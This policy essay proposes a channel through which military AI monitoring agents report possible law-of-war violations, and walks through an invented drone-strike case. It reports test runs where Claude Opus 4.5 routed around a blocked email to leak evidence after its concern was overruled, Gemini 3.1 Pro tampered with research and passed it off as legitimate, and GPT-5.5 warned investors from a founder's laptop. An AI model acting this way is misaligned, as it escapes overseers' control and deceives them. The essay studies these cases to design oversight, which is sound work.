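OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules both discourage their models from reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative. Lynch and colleagues quote OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which bans "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" and gives whistleblowing as an example. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but its models should not pursue that goal by themselves. They should follow a chain of command made up of OpenAI's rules and the instructions of developers and users.

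Anthropic published its rules for Claude in January in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes that document as the "final authority" on how the model should behave. *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude that when it has reason to depart from its instructions, it should prefer the most cautious action available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. It also asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Anthropic does not yet trust the model's judgment on such matters.

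One of the 2026 tests shows the kind of behavior the companies fear. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as an office assistant, raised its concern about the misleading safety claim with the company's leaders, who considered and rejected it. The claim went public, and a key file disappeared. The model tried to email outside auditors, and when the system blocked the message, it gave evidence to a nervous junior employee and drafted a post for her to publish. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead researcher, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that even if the model's motives were ethical, this was "clearly an example of AI out of control".

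An authorised channel would avoid most of this conflict. If the Department of Defense instructs an agent to send certain evidence to the department's inspector general, sending it is part of the agent's job. The department would have to write that instruction at a level the unit cannot change, or a colonel could tell the agent to ignore it. Tests would also need to change. A test that the programmer Willison described in 2025 searched logs for any attempt to report wrongdoing to a government agency or the media, so it could have counted an authorised report as a failure.

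### Six requirements

Each requirement below answers a failure in the human record. The last column gives the strength of the support for it.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| An authorised recipient outside the accused's command | Thompson's report from My Lai reached Barker, whose troops were doing the killing | Strong evidence from human cases |
| More than one recipient | The Pentagon watch centre could not find four reports that commands had apparently sent | Analogy, with some human evidence |
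| A record that operators cannot alter | Someone removed the opinion that a violation may have occurred from one copy of the Baghuz casualty report | Evidence from human cases and AI tests |
| Forwarding even when a recipient thinks the report is not credible | Task forces in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria were not forwarding such allegations | An existing rule, with little evidence about its effects |
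| Escalation after a set time | Investigators first heard of the Mosul stabbing after about eleven months | Analogy |
| A human who decides what follows | A duty sergeant neither logged nor passed on a father's warning about the Maywand murders | Analogy for naming the person; AI tests for not leaving the decision to the agent |

The evidence is strongest for reporting to an outside recipient. The cases from My Lai, Abu Ghraib and Maywand that reached trial did so only after investigators outside the unit had the information. The evidence for adding a second recipient is mainly Ridenhour's letter, which he sent to so many officials that no one of them could suppress it. Under the probabilities used earlier for a broken chain, one outside office that works half the time raises the chance that a report gets through to 53 per cent, and two such offices would raise it to 76 per cent if they were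 independent. If both answer to the same official, the chance could fall back towards 53 per cent.

Neither the operators nor the agent should be able to change the record. In a third scenario from the 2026 tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro tampered with a research project in 11 of 20 runs and presented the work as legitimate. A separate recorder should therefore copy the evidence before the agent writes anything about it.

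The reporting agent also should not have helped choose the target. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents built on language models will interpret the evidence before a human sees it, by deciding which sensors to trust and how to reconcile conflicting data. If such an agent mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, it will probably make the same mistake when it checks the strike. It would be in much the same position as Colonel Henderson investigating his own brigade.

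Automatically escalating a report after a set time has the least support. Nobody in the documented cases tried it, and the right interval is a guess. But it is easy to implement, and it removes the advantage an officer gains by doing nothing.

### One strike, step by step

In an invented case, Colonel Dane commands a drone task force that suspects a truck of carrying rockets and follows it to a market yard. A monitoring agent, which controls no weapons, counts 26 people around the truck, nine of them apparently children, and sends the count to the operations room. Dane opens the message at 14:03 and orders the strike at 14:05. That evening his staff record that the strike killed six fighters in an empty yard.

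The recorder has already copied the video, the warning and the time Dane opened it to a store run by Army criminal investigators. His technicians can read the copies but cannot change them. If he tells one of them to delete the original, the store will also record the deletion.

At 19:00 the agent compares the log with the video, as the department's instructions require, and finds that they conflict. It reports that 26 people were visible, that the log describes an empty yard, and that someone using Dane's account opened the warning two minutes before the order. It does not say whether the strike was disproportionate.

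The report goes to the investigators' duty desk and to the Department of Defense Inspector General. A copy goes to the combatant commander's legal office, because the directive makes the commander responsible for collecting reports of reportable incidents. Someone in that office might warn Dane, but by then he can no longer reach the evidence.

The next morning an official in the inspector general's office calls the task force. A major tells him that the 26 people were fighters collecting weapons, and the official believes him. The investigators already have the video, which shows a child carrying a bucket. Under this design the official may write that he finds the report not credible, but he must send that opinion to the investigators and cannot close the matter himself.

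If no investigator signs a decision within 72 hours, the system sends the report to the head of their agency. If two weeks pass without a decision, it sends the report to staff with the necessary security clearance on the congressional armed services committees. In this case, an investigator named Ortiz opens the file on the second day, orders the task force to preserve its chat messages and arranges interviews.

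Ortiz may find that Dane had a reliable report that a rocket launch was minutes away, which could have justified the strike, and that a tired clerk copied the wrong entry into the log. Or she may find that Dane told the clerk to write "empty". The agent's report would be the same either way. If Ortiz finds evidence of murder, a special trial counsel decides whether to charge Dane.

### What it would cost

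False alarms would be the most common problem. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gave an AI agent 60 possible fraud cases that a simpler program had already classified. The agent was right in 39. It changed the program's answer in eight cases, and six of those changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The study was small and did not involve war, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent's review will improve on an earlier classification.

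With so many strikes, even a low error rate would produce many false reports. Bowman reports that the United States and Israel hit some 17,000 targets in Iran. If an agent checked that many strikes and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, it would send 170 false reports, about seven for each of the two dozen remaining specialists. At 5 per cent it would send 850, or about 35 each. People who receive that many false reports will start to skim them. Filtering would reduce the load, but it would also bring back the problem that forwarding every report was meant to solve. Ranking the reports would be better, because investigators could read the most serious first and keep the rest for comparison.

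A leaked report could help the enemy, since the video shows where drones were looking and what they could see. An enemy could also stage evidence to get an effective commander suspended. The system should therefore use classified networks and send reports only to fixed addresses. It can wait for a safe connection, because an investigation does not need the report within seconds. Fixed addresses would also guard against the agent's own mistakes. For example, in some runs of the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 used the founder's laptop to warn investors directly.

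Soldiers may come to see the agent as an informer. Probasco and Jang ask what would happen if a commander ignored the drone or fired on it, but soldiers could also quietly leave it at the base. A SEAL's helmet camera in Mosul stopped after filming the prisoner's arrival. Someone outside the unit should therefore ask about any gap in the recording. The agent should also report only possible violations of the law of war. The soldiers surveyed in Iraq were even less willing to report a comrade for breaking general orders than for killing a civilian, and an agent that reported breaches such as drinking would confirm any suspicion that it was an informer.

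The hardest problem to design around is the loss of the people who should receive the agent's reports. When Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, tried to send records to Southern Command, which directed the boat strikes, the command replied that it had no infrastructure to deal with them, according to Truthout. President Trump dismissed the Department of Defense's inspector general in January 2025, along with those of many other agencies. A defence secretary who has approved an unlawful operation may also control the budgets and appointments of the people who should hear about it. Congress could write the list of recipients into law and include its own committees. A secretary could still cut the budgets of the offices in his department, but he could not quietly remove them from the list.
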